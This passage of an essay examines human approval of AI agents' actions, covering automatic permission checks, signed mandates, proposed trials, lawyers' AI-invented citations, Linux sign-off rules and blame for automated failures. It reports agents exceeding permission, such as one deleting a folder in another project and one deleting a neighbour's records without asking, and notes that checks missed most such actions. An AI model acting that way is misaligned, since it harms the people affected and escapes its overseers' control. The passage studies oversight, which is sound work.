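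The check lets most actions run and blocks those it classes as risky. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the software goes back to asking for manual approval. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

This change makes it harder to justify requiring a signature for every action, because that brings back the prompts people were approving without much thought. Asking for a fingerprint might slow people down, but it might also give them another reason to switch the prompts off. A standing mandate fits the new arrangement better, and so does Schrock's plan to reserve signatures for rare, high-risk actions.

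But a general check can't replace the mandate. Li and colleagues replayed 50 real work sessions in which agents had gone beyond the user's earlier permission 291 times. An early version of Claude Code's automatic check stopped six of these actions, while the researchers' own system flagged 278. In one session, an agent with permission to work on one project deleted a folder in another, and the check let it through. The researchers' own definition of going too far favoured their system, but the result illustrates a limit of checks that look for commands that are dangerous in themselves. Paying a supplier £4,800 is an ordinary action, and whether it is right depends on what Reid authorized.

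A check that compares actions with the user's instructions can catch more of these cases. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that reduced unauthorized effects from 52 to 6 in 120 simulated attacks on one AI agent. In 120 harmless runs, completed tasks fell only from 104 to 100. A signed mandate would give such a monitor a reliable statement of what the person had allowed.

The mandate must still be narrow enough to restrict what the agent can do. If Reid gets tired of prompts, she may sign a mandate as broad as the rules many Claude Code users wrote. While the automatic check is on, Claude Code suspends rules that would allow any program to run. A payment provider could similarly reject a mandate with no spending limit.

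Checks could also improve the requests that still reach a person. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions, 100 of them harmful, and a check flags 89 percent of the harmful ones and 1 percent of the rest. The person then sees 1,088 requests, of which about one in 12 is harmful, instead of one in 1,000. In the reading model, this makes it much more worthwhile to read them. (The 1 percent is an assumption, and 11 harmful actions still get past the check.)

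People may not respond that way, though. In Yan's experiment, seven of every ten prompts in the group with an AI reviewer concerned an overreaching action, compared with seven of 18 in the group asked to approve every action. The group with the reviewer still blocked no more of the overreaching actions. Ten prompts may have been too few for people to notice how often something was wrong. If so, Reid's screen should show why she is being asked about the payment, for instance because the account number is new.

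### An experiment on signing versus clicking

*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) combines the two kinds of signature for coding agents. A person signs a mandate with a passkey, a secret key that she unlocks with her phone or computer. The mandate lists which actions need a fresh signature, such as publishing a software package. Ganesan expects the design to stop a type of worm that spread by stealing programmers' credentials and publishing infected packages, partly because a person would have to approve each publication. That approval step helps only if the person refuses to publish the infected packages. Ganesan has not yet built the full system, and acknowledges that "whether people review such prompts carefully needs user studies".

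Searches of research preprints found no experiment that randomly assigned people to approve an agent's action either by signing with a personal key or by clicking, though one may have appeared elsewhere. The experiments by Anthropic, Yan, and Hossain and colleagues varied or measured other things, so they don't show whether a signature would have raised the refusal rate.

A trial could answer the question with people who already approve payments at work. They would all see the same screen with the same information, but approve in one of three ways:

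| Way of approving | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Clicking a button while logged in under one's own name | Nothing (the control group) |
| Giving a fingerprint, which the firm records in its database | The effort of the gesture |
| Giving a fingerprint that signs the payment with a personal key | The signature and what the person believes about it |

The last two groups would make the same gesture, so any difference between them would come from the signature. The researchers would tell the signing group that the record would be hard to deny and that an outsider could verify it. Half the people in each group would also know that a manager would question them about a random one in 100 of their approvals. If signing improved decisions only for those people, the benefit would depend on somebody asking questions.

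About one request in 200 would be a planted payment with a wrong account number, which the software would block even if the person approved it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting such errors to check whether oversight works. Participants would agree beforehand to occasional tests but get no feedback during the trial, since frequent feedback would teach them to expect fakes.

The main outcomes would be the share of planted payments that people caught, the share of legitimate payments they refused or delayed, and how long they spent reading. The software could also record whether people opened the invoice, because a screen can stay open when nobody is reading it. The researchers would also count requests for broader mandates. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could use it to judge performance. The researchers should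 therefore not share individual results with managers.

The trial should last at least six months. People can start refusing fewer requests within a single session, and they may attend to a new signing procedure for a few weeks just because it is new. With forty approvals a day, each person would handle about 5,000 requests in six months, including 25 planted ones. The researchers could then compare the first month with the last.

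To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 14 to 20 percent, the trial would need about 610 planted payments for each way of approving if every decision were independent. But someone who is careful on one decision tends to be careful on others, so 25 decisions by one person provide less information than 25 by different people. With a moderate correlation of 0.2 between one person's decisions, the trial would need about 140 people for each way of approving, or roughly 430 in total. Finding out whether questions change the effect of signing would require considerably more people.

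Rare signatures would be harder to test. Someone who signs twice a month makes only 12 decisions in six months, so planting more than one error among them would make errors unrealistically common. With one planted error per person, the trial would need about 610 people for each way of approving, or more than 1,800 altogether.

A cheaper first study would repeat Anthropic's experiment and have half the testers sign. With 1,053 people, it would have a good chance of detecting a rise in refusals from 13.6 to about 20 percent. A company could probably run it in a few weeks. If signing made no difference, that might be because the testers still had nothing to lose.

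## Lawyers and programmers who sign for work done by AI

American lawyers who sign court filings drafted by AI have something to lose, unlike the testers who approved dangerous commands for Anthropic. A judge can fine a lawyer or remove her from the case if part of the filing turns out to be invented. Programmers who contribute to Linux, the operating system behind most web servers and Android phones, also put their names to AI-written code. Both groups resemble Anna Reid more closely than auditors do, because they sign for a machine's work. But they usually ask for the work themselves and can spend an afternoon checking it, whereas the agent's requests arrive in Reid's queue whether or not she has time to check them.

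### What a lawyer's signature certifies

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to sign every pleading and written motion in a federal civil case. People without a lawyer sign their own. Whoever presents the paper certifies four things, to the best of their knowledge after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances":

- The filing has no improper purpose, such as harassment or delay.
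- Its legal arguments rest on existing law, or on a serious argument for changing the law.
- Its factual claims have evidence behind them, or probably will after investigation.
- Its denials of the other side's factual claims are also justified.

A lawyer can sign by typing her name on a paper filed through her court account. If she signs without checking the paper, she has falsely certified that she made an inquiry. Reid's tap on "approve" does not certify that any inquiry was made.

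In 1989 the Supreme Court held that under Rule 11, judges could punish only the individual who signed a court filing, not the law firm. The Court wanted signers to understand that the duty was theirs alone. Since a 1993 amendment, a firm has normally shared responsibility for its lawyers' violations.

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the first famous AI case, the lawyer Steven Schwartz researched a passenger's injury claim with ChatGPT, which invented several court decisions. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing without reading any of the cases it cited. The judge wrote that a fake opinion "is not 'existing law'" (quoted in Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*) and fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 between them.

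Schwartz said he had not known that ChatGPT could make up cases, and LoDuca trusted a colleague of many years. In terms of the reading model, both thought the error rate was close to zero, so no realistic sanction would have made checking seem worthwhile. Later cases are a better test of whether signing makes lawyers careful, because by then the risk was well known.

### Counting invented citations

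Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of such cases. He generally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. He had found 2,334 by November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

Earlier totals come from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025), the database itself and the software company Vaquill AI. Together they show how fast it grew:

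| Period | Total at the end | Cases added per day |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June to 16 December 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
| To 23 April 2026 | 1,340 | 5.1 |
| To 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |
| To 23 November 2026 | 2,334 | 3.4 |

Robert also reports a decline within 2026, from 462 cases in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. The true decline may be smaller, because Charlotin keeps finding older decisions and the recent figures will probably rise. His database had 690 cases in mid-December 2025, but subtracting the 2026 cases from the latest total leaves 944 from earlier years.

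Of 50 decisions in the database dated 2 to 22 April 2026, 31 concerned people representing themselves and 19 concerned lawyers. In federal civil cases both groups make the same certification, but only lawyers can lose a licence. These counts don't show that the threat to their licences makes lawyers more careful, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings each group makes, and because lawyers also have training and research tools that most other people lack.

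### Harsher penalties and repeated errors

The consequences varied widely in the 19 cases against lawyers from April. Courts had imposed a penalty or costs in five, given a warning in four, and ordered the lawyer to explain why they should not be sanctioned in six. The other four had no recorded sanction. One of those four involved Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading New York firm, which apologised and corrected its filing after the opposing lawyers found the errors.

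The harshest outcome was in *United States v. Farris*, where a federal appeals court removed the lawyer from the case, denied payment for the work done, and referred the lawyer for possible discipline. The database lists the AI tool as CoCounsel, a legal research product. In a Massachusetts insurance dispute covered in Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*, a federal judge found fictitious or inaccurate citations in three filings, barred a lawyer from representing the plaintiffs, and ordered payment of up to $10,000 in costs.

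A court can act on an error even when nobody establishes how it arose. On 4 December 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court referred a lawyer to its disciplinary counsel for citing two fictitious cases in a criminal appeal. She admitted that she had not checked enough but denied using generative AI to write the section that cited them. The court said that lawyers must verify their citations whether or not they use AI, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026).

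In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), an Alabama case, Judge Anna Manasco wrote that if fines and public embarrassment were effective deterrents, "there would not be so many cases to cite". She publicly reprimanded three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. Other judges still use small fines. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes one who fined a lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course on using AI in legal practice.

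Some lawyers have cited made-up cases again after being caught. Scientific American describes an Alabama lawyer who promised not to cite made-up cases again, then did so in the next sentence. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* discusses a New York appeal in which the opposing lawyer found six invented cases in the opening brief. In the reply brief, the appellant's lawyer acknowledged a serious error but cited more invented cases. The appeal papers contained 23 fake citations in all.

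Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. When he learned that quotations in his filing did not exist, he deleted the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases in place. The judge fined him $2,500 personally. The lawyers in such cases knew that someone was checking and that their names were on the filings. They are also an unusual group, because lawyers who corrected their work properly after a first warning had no second error to report.

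### Why the counts don't settle whether signing works

Manasco's remark infers from the number of cases that the penalties are failing. But the number of recorded cases depends on several things:

recorded cases = AI-assisted filings × share with invented material left in × share that a court notices and writes about

If the number of AI-assisted filings quadrupled while sanctions halved the share of them that contained invented material, judges would see twice as many filings with invented material even though the sanctions had worked. AI use has grown. Hicks cites a survey in which 96 percent of law firms' summer associates, who are mostly students, said they used AI at work in 2026, up from 80 percent a year earlier.

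The counts show that signatures and sanctions don't prevent every unread filing, but not how many more there would have been without them. Charlotin told Robert that there aren't that many cases, all things considered.

The 2026 decline is just as hard to interpret. Charlotin credits it largely to better AI, though more careful lawyers could have contributed. The errors may also have become harder to spot. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites a federal appeals court's observation in February that the problem is now often false quotations or false statements of law. Someone who confirms only that a case exists will miss those. In the April decisions, 5 of the 19 cases involving lawyers had only false quotations or misrepresented sources, compared with 2 of the 31 cases involving self-represented litigants. Lawyers may be more likely to check that a case exists than what it says, but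 the numbers are too small to be sure.

Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Filings Show Lawyers Must Do More Than Check Citations* (2026) describes filings in which every cited case is real but no lawyer seems to have thought about the argument. Counting invented citations would not reveal this problem.

Better AI can also cancel out the effect of harsher sanctions. In the reading model, if the sanction rises tenfold while the AI's error rate falls to a tenth, a lawyer has no more reason to check than before. Quicker checks would help in either case. The non-profit Free Law Project offers free tools for comparing AI's legal work with real court records. If software can confirm in a minute that every cited case exists, that check is worth running even when errors are rare. The lawyer would still have to read the cases to see whether they support her argument.

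### Certifying that the citations exist

Some courts have required lawyers to make a statement about AI or citations in addition to signing as usual. In 2023, Judge Brantley Starr of Texas began requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked its output. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi proposed a similar rule that year, then dropped it in 2024. Critics argue that Rule 11 already covers the problem.

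Florida's Supreme Court has since changed its rules to require people who submit filings to verify that the legal authorities they identify "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The wording is promising because the most effective promise in the oath experiments also named the exact behaviour at issue. The rule applies however the lawyer found the cases, so nobody has to prove that AI wrote anything.

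Courts adopted these rules at different times, so researchers could test them the way Bédard and colleagues tested the Canadian audit rules. They would need to draw filings at random and check every citation. If they counted sanctions instead, a new rule could appear to make filings worse because judges had started checking more closely.

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 citations were invented in 2025 alone. Because the audit covered all the papers in several collections, not just those that had drawn complaints, it could trace a sharp rise after language models came into wide use. Scientists put their names on their papers too, though most don't certify that each reference exists.

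### What "Signed-off-by" means in Linux

Anyone who contributes a change to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, must add a line like this:

```
Signed-off-by: Jo Smith <jo@example.com>
```

With this line, Smith certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short text that the project adopted in 2004 after a company claimed that Linux contained its code. She confirms that she wrote the change or otherwise has the right to submit it under an open-source licence, and she accepts that her contribution will stay on public record indefinitely. A maintainer, who looks after one part of the kernel, adds another sign-off when passing the change on, so readers can trace its route much as they could with Dalugoda's protocol for AI agents.

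The certificate doesn't cover whether the code works. The kernel has a separate "Reviewed-by" line for someone who has examined the change technically and believes it is sound. So Smith's sign-off is mainly a statement of her right to submit the code, and anyone who takes it as evidence of careful checking is reading extra meaning into it, like the lawyers and doctors in Victoroff's satire.

For AI-written code, the project adds that meaning in its rules. *AI Coding Assistants*, a page in the current Linux kernel documentation, forbids AI agents from adding the sign-off line because only humans can legally certify the origin of a contribution. The person who submits the code must review all of it, make sure it meets the licence requirements, add her own sign-off and take full responsibility.

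The line is ordinary text that anyone can type. In 2020 researchers at the University of Minnesota used invented names to submit and sign off on deliberately flawed changes, to see whether maintainers would notice. A cryptographic signature on a commit (a saved change and its place in the project's history) would show that someone with a particular key had signed that exact version. In Git, the program that Linux developers use to track changes, `git commit -s` adds the typed line and `git commit -S` makes the cryptographic signature.

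Contributors usually send their changes by email, and a maintainer then applies them to a newer version of the code. This creates a new commit with a different hash, so the contributor's signature no longer matches. In April 2026, Blake (2026) withdrew a proposal to the kernel mailing list for a signed "Acted-By" line after other developers pointed out that its signatures would similarly have become invalid on most changes submitted to the kernel.

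### A disclosure rule that few people followed

For much of 2026, the Linux kernel project also asked contributors to add an "Assisted-by" line when AI had helped with a change. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports that 1,884 of 18,533 changes in one development cycle, or about 10 percent, carried the line. One maintainer guessed that roughly 90 percent of contributors used language models, though the two percentages aren't directly comparable because one counts changes and the other counts people. Most developers at the project's October meeting agreed that the line gave reviewers too little information, and they decided to drop it.

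Some contributors didn't know about the rule, others kept quiet because they feared a backlash, and few maintainers asked. The sign-off is much more common because the project's software flags any change that lacks one. But the software can only check whether the line is there, so contributors can comply without reading their code, just as Reid can produce a valid receipt without opening the invoice.

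The kernel's documentation now requires an AI assistant that reports a nontrivial bug to try to write a small program that triggers it, and to state anything it could not build or test. A maintainer can run that program herself. The program is closer to the informative signal in Holmström's model than a signature is, because it shows some of the work done to check the bug.

### How closely programmers read AI-written code

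Studies of code review before 2026 mostly measured what happened to the code or what programmers said they did. Watanabe and colleagues, in *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), examined 567 proposed changes that people made with Claude Code across 157 open-source projects. Maintainers accepted 83.8 percent of them, compared with 91 percent of similar changes written by people. Of the accepted AI-assisted changes, 54.9 percent were merged unmodified.

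Maintainers were therefore somewhat more selective with AI-written code, and they rejected it far more often than Claude Code users reject permission prompts. But an unmodified change may have been good already, so the figures don't show how carefully anyone read it.

Becker and colleagues at METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, followed 16 experienced open-source developers through 246 tasks in early 2025. Three-quarters said they read every line of AI-written code, and the group accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions. They worked on projects they knew well and cared about, with AI that made frequent mistakes. In a survey of more than 1,100 developers by Sonar, a company that sells tools for checking code, 96 percent didn't fully trust AI-written code to be correct, but only 48 percent said they always checked it before adding it to their project.

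Both reading figures are developers' self-reports, and people in the hiring experiment said they had checked more than the software recorded. None of these studies compared developers who had to sign for their code with developers who didn't.

Reviewers can catch errors even in the work of someone with an enormous reputation at stake. In October 2026 Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, submitted a set of changes for which Claude Code, under his direction, had written the code and tests and reviewed the result. Torvalds had run the speed tests himself. Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) reports that other developers then found a race condition, an error that appears only when operations run in a certain order.

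However, human reviewers have limited time. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* reports that a reviewer gave up those duties because of the volume of poor AI-written changes. Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, reports that the project now also uses AI to review submissions, and that one developer said several leading models examine each change to weed out false findings.

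### Volume, detection and punishment

| | US lawyer | Linux contributor |
|---|---|---|
| What one person signs | Briefs that may each cite dozens of cases | Around nine changes in a release cycle of two months or so |
| Who looks for errors | Opposing lawyers, judges and their clerks | Maintainers, other developers, automated tests and AI reviewers |
| When they look | After filing | Mostly before the change enters the kernel |
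| Personal penalty | Fines, costs, removal from a case, professional discipline | Rejection, lost trust and, rarely, a ban |

The figure of nine changes is an average based on an assumed total of about 2,000 contributors, as in other recent cycles. Individual contributions range from one to hundreds.

Lawyers face heavier penalties, but Linux contributors can expect someone to examine their work before anyone uses it. In the reading model, a small, nearly certain sanction can encourage as much checking as a large, unlikely one. The evidence doesn't show which profession reads more carefully, because invented citations are much easier to count than changes the contributor never read.

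Opposing lawyers have a strong reason to look for mistakes, and UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* describes reviewing the other side's citations as a professional obligation too. Reid has no opponent who reads her approvals. Marsh Timber would eventually complain if her payment went to a thief's account, but it might have little reason to mention that she had paid the same invoice twice.

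## Who is blamed when a signed authorization goes wrong

Suppose Marsh Timber does complain. The £4,800 has gone to a thief's account, and the receipt shows that Anna Reid approved the payment on her own phone. Her employer set the payment policy, a software company built the agent, and a bank sent the money, but only Reid's name is on the approval.

When a signed authorization goes wrong, the nearest person may take the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes this pattern in complex automated systems. A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the driver, and the blamed person similarly protects the technology and the people who designed and ran it.

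Her first example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained out of the reactor. The control room's instruments misled the operators into thinking there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks, a front-page Los Angeles Times headline blamed the accident primarily on human error. The operators had made a serious mistake, but the plant's designers had given them no direct reading of the water level they needed to know, and its managers had kept the reactor running through weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

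A person can also be at fault and still take more than their share of the blame. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Arizona. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) points out that prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, although the car's software had failed to recognise Herzberg. The driver, who had been looking at her phone, pleaded guilty to a lesser charge in 2023. Federal investigators also criticised Uber for supervising its safety drivers poorly, but prosecutors did not charge the company.

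### When many people sign

The opposite worry is that nobody will be held accountable. Suppose the warehouse manager confirmed the delivery, Reid approved the payment, a director set the payment policy, and an automatic check raised no alarm. Each person can say they relied on the others. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands.

After a failure, the public may blame the operator while the designers, managers and suppliers each point to the complexity of the system. *Unsafe at any AUC* calls this pattern "Kick the Can".

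Supporters of signed authorizations can reply that a signed chain also exposes people further up. Schrock's receipt contains a hash of the payment policy in force, so an investigator can check which version applied and ask who approved it. If a director signed a standing mandate with no limit on the total, the chain includes her signature too.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, give a philosophical argument for asking that director to explain. They imagine a research-group leader whose agent handles her email and, over time, turns down a student's requests for supervision. She never saw the individual refusals, but she set the agent's priorities and could have taken precautions, so she owes the student an explanation. She may not deserve blame, because she may have a good justification or excuse. The company that supplied the agent may also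 owe a full explanation. They write that "responsibility is not a pie," meaning that one party's share doesn't shrink when another party also owes an explanation.

The weakness of this reply is that a chain of signatures contains only decisions that somebody signed. Nobody signs the decision to send Reid forty requests in a morning, or to leave her without a colleague to share them. Baum and colleagues also warn that documented limits and inspection records can end up giving only the appearance of oversight. The receipts would expose Reid's working conditions only if a manager also signed for her workload.

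### How observers divide blame

Several recent experiments asked ordinary people to judge such cases. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, had people read about an AI system that made money for its user by hacking bank accounts. Participants rated how much the user and the AI were to blame, each on a separate scale from 0 to 100:

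| Who chose what | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user ordered the hacking | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| The user asked for money and the AI chose hacking | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 49.4 | 73.2 |

The user received much more blame when she had specified the method. A standing mandate leaves some choices to the agent, as in the second row. Per-action approval is closer to the first row because it puts Reid's signature on the exact payment, and this could increase the blame she gets. The comparison is imperfect, because the user in the first row wanted a crime and Reid would have approved the payment in good faith.

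The same experiments give some support to the worry about many hands. When the story divided the AI into a language model and a separate tool that carried out its plans, blame for the user who had only asked for money fell from 49.7 to 28.2. Adding a careless developer also made participants judge the user less harshly. Participants rated each party on a separate scale, so they could blame one more without blaming another less.

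In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) studied whom people hold responsible when a two-member team at a bank makes a harmful lending mistake and nobody can tell which member caused it. Across four studies with about 1,800 people in total, participants held a human member 7 to 14 points out of 100 more responsible when the other member was an AI than when it was another person. They did so even when they imagined themselves as the employee. The best-fitting explanation was that participants saw the AI as having less autonomy.

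This result is consistent with the table, because observers may blame an AI more than its user and still blame the user more than they would if she had worked with a human colleague. If Reid's assistant had prepared the bad payment, people might have assumed the assistant could have spoken up. The studies used imagined mistakes, though, and Nyilasy and colleagues did not register their plans in advance.

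Courts cannot make an AI system pay compensation, so jurors who blame the AI must shift that blame to someone else or drop it. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to that blame. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two cases each and to divide 100 percent of the fault among the victim, the AI company, the user and the AI. Then they explained that the AI could not legally be at fault and asked the participants to divide the fault again.

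In one case, a restaurant owner gave an agent the password to a server he shared with a neighbour and asked it to fix his slow website. To free up space, the agent deleted the neighbour's business records without asking, which cost the neighbour $100,000.

Of the 190 people whose answers in both cases passed an attention check, 36 percent put some fault on the AI in at least one case. The next table shows how one participant in another case, about a leaked manuscript, changed the division, with two alternatives for comparison:

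| | Victim | AI company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| If the company took the AI's whole share | 10% | 55% | 35% | |
| If all three shared it in proportion | 11.8% | 47.1% | 41.2% | |
| Actual second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | |

By the first standard, some of the AI's fault moved to the victim, the user or both in 73 percent of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI. But much of this shift comes from people scaling up the remaining shares to total 100. In 27 percent of answers, the victim or the user received more fault than proportional scaling would give them, which is better evidence that people sometimes shift blame towards them.

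Nobody in these cases signed anything, but the server case suggests how a signature could matter. Participants learned that the AI company could easily have built a feature that asked for consent before deleting files. If it had, and the restaurant owner had tapped "yes" without understanding which files would be deleted, the company could have defended itself by producing his approval.

Neither the hacking story nor the server case included an employer, so they don't show how observers would divide blame between Reid and her firm. An outsider who lost money could usually sue the firm for an employee's negligence, but her manager might still use the receipt to blame her.

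### Overruling an AI that turns out to be right

Research on radiologists comes closer to a professional who signs. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people judged radiologists who had missed an abnormality on a scan. In one of the two cases, the patient had bleeding in the brain:

| What the mock jurors learned | Share who sided with the patient |
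|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | just over 56% |
| The AI had also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI had also missed it, and how often its "all clear" is wrong | about one-third |
| The AI had found the bleed | nearly three-quarters |

The radiologist made the same mistake each time, but people judged it more harshly when an AI system had caught what the radiologist missed, and more leniently when they knew that the system itself made mistakes. How much people blame Reid could vary in the same way. If an automatic check had flagged the new account number and she approved the payment anyway, the log would contain both the warning and her signature. If the check had passed the payment, she could say that it had missed the problem too.

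This gives her a reason to follow the check whether or not it is right. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says radiologists have an incentive to go along with AI because overruling it and being wrong would count against them. Patients then face unnecessary scans and worry. At Reid's firm, honest suppliers would be paid late. Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* describes an earlier experiment with 2,000 American adults that had a similar result. The legal scholars who ran it concluded that doctors who follow AI advice, even on nonstandard treatment, are likely to be safer from lawsuits than many people think.

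The order of work also affected blame. In a later experiment, reported in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the AI flagged a brain bleed and the radiologist wrongly ruled it out. When he had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 75 percent of mock jurors (106 of 142) sided with the patient. That fell to 53 percent (74 of 140) when he had first read it without the AI and then again with it. A firm could use the same order by having Reid compare the account numbers before the software shows her its assessment. This would protect her somewhat if something went wrong, and give the firm a judgment that the software had not influenced.

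Radiologists disagree about who should answer for an AI's errors. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41 percent expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility, and another 41 percent favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

### The Post Office and its branch accounts

For more than a decade, the British Post Office used subpostmasters' own confirmed accounts as evidence against them. Subpostmasters ran its branches under contract, and from 1999 it required them to use Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. At the end of each accounting period, a subpostmaster had to confirm that the branch's cash and stock matched Horizon's figures. If Horizon showed a shortfall, the subpostmaster could pay the difference or accept it as a debt to settle later. The software had no button for disputing it, and a branch that did not complete its accounts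 could not keep trading normally.

Lee Castleton, who ran a Post Office branch in Bridlington, repeatedly rang the helpline about shortfalls he could not explain. The Post Office sued him for about £26,000. In 2007 a High Court judge held that, because Castleton had signed off the accounts, it was up to him to prove them wrong. He had no lawyer and could not. The judge also ordered him to pay the Post Office's legal costs of about £321,000, and he went bankrupt.

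Other subpostmasters confirmed figures they knew to be wrong, because they needed to open the next morning and could not find the missing money. They could then be prosecuted for the false confirmation itself. Jo Hamilton was charged with theft over a shortfall of about £36,000 at her village branch in Hampshire, and pleaded guilty to false accounting.

In two judgments in *Bates v Post Office* (2019), Mr Justice Fraser rejected much of the Post Office's case and found that bugs in Horizon could cause shortfalls. In one case, at Dalmellington in Scotland, a screen failed to close after a subpostmaster entered a cash delivery of £8,000, and Horizon recorded it four times, so she appeared to be £24,000 short. Fraser also found that Fujitsu staff could insert transactions into a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge. In the older version of Horizon, these could look as if someone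 at the branch had entered them. The Post Office had publicly denied for years that remote changes were possible.

The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more in 2024. Sir Wyn Williams, who chaired the public inquiry, wrote in the first volume of its report (2025) that about 1,000 people had been convicted. He found that some Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that Horizon could make errors while the Post Office maintained that the system's data was always accurate.

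If every transaction had needed a signature from a personal key held at the branch, entries that Fujitsu inserted remotely would have lacked a valid one. But keys would not have prevented the error at Dalmellington, because an honest subpostmaster would have signed for what the software had recorded. In the reading model, her chance of finding the cause of an error was close to zero, however closely she looked. Castleton's calls to the helpline show that he was paying attention. He needed Fujitsu's technical records and someone to interpret them, and his opponent in court controlled access to both.

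### Who pays for an authenticated payment

Banks have long had to decide who pays when a customer seems to have authorized a fraudulent payment. Under English law, the bank generally bears the loss from a forged signature on a paper cheque. Cards and PINs made it harder to decide who should pay, because the bank's records could show that someone had entered the right PIN but not who.

Britain moved its shops to chip and PIN between 2003 and 2006. According to the card industry's figures, fraud in face-to-face sales fell from £219 million in 2004 to £72 million in 2009. Over the same years, fraud in purchases by phone, post and internet, where a thief needed no PIN, rose from £151 million to £266 million. From 2005, shops without the new terminals also had to bear fraud losses that the terminals would have prevented.

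The new record could make it harder for customers who still lost money in a shop to get a refund. In *Chip and PIN Is Broken*, Murdoch, Drimer and colleagues (2010) built a device that let a thief use a stolen card with any PIN. The device signalled to the terminal that the card had accepted the PIN, and the terminal printed "Verified by PIN" on the receipt. A bank that relied on that receipt would have concluded that the customer had made the purchase or been careless with the PIN.

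Ross Anderson argued in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001) that such rules affect how careful banks are. When American customers disputed a cash withdrawal, the bank had to prove them wrong, while British banks could more easily insist that their systems were secure. Yet British banks suffered more fraud, which Anderson attributed to staff who grew careless because they did not have to take complaints seriously. The two countries differed in other ways, but the comparison raises the possibility, which the reading model leaves out, that Reid's signature makes her firm less careful. If the firm can blame her for a bad payment, it has less reason to improve her screen.

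Under Europe's second Payment Services Directive, a bank's record that someone used a customer's card or app is not necessarily enough to prove that she authorized the payment. For most online payments, the directive also requires strong customer authentication, which combines two kinds of proof, such as a phone and a fingerprint. For remote payments, the authentication must tie the approval to the exact amount and payee, much as Schrock's protocol does. If a bank fails to require this authentication, the customer bears no loss unless she acted fraudulently.

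These protections cover payments that the customer did not authorize. Fraudsters have therefore turned to persuading customers to authorize payments themselves. The *Report on Payment Fraud* (2025) by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank found that strong authentication still reduced fraud, especially with cards. It put total payment fraud in the European Economic Area at €4.2 billion in 2024. Users bore about 85 percent of the losses from fraudulent bank transfers, largely because criminals had tricked them into ordering the transfers.

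So fraud can fall while the users who sign pay more for it. In a hypothetical case where total losses fall from £100 million to £60 million but users' share rises from 20 to 70 percent, users' losses rise from £20 million to £42 million. A firm that introduces signatures should likewise track both how many bad payments go out and who pays for them.

Britain has since moved some of these losses back to the banks. In *Philipp v Barclays* (2023), fraudsters had tricked a couple into sending £700,000 abroad. The Supreme Court held that a bank must normally carry out a customer's clear instruction and has no general duty to ask whether the customer is being deceived. Since 7 October 2024, however, banks have had to reimburse most victims who were tricked into authorizing a domestic transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks split the cost equally. They can deduct up to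 £100 and refuse customers who were grossly negligent, but neither exception applies to vulnerable people. According to the Payment Systems Regulator, banks returned 86 percent of the money covered by the rule in its first three months.

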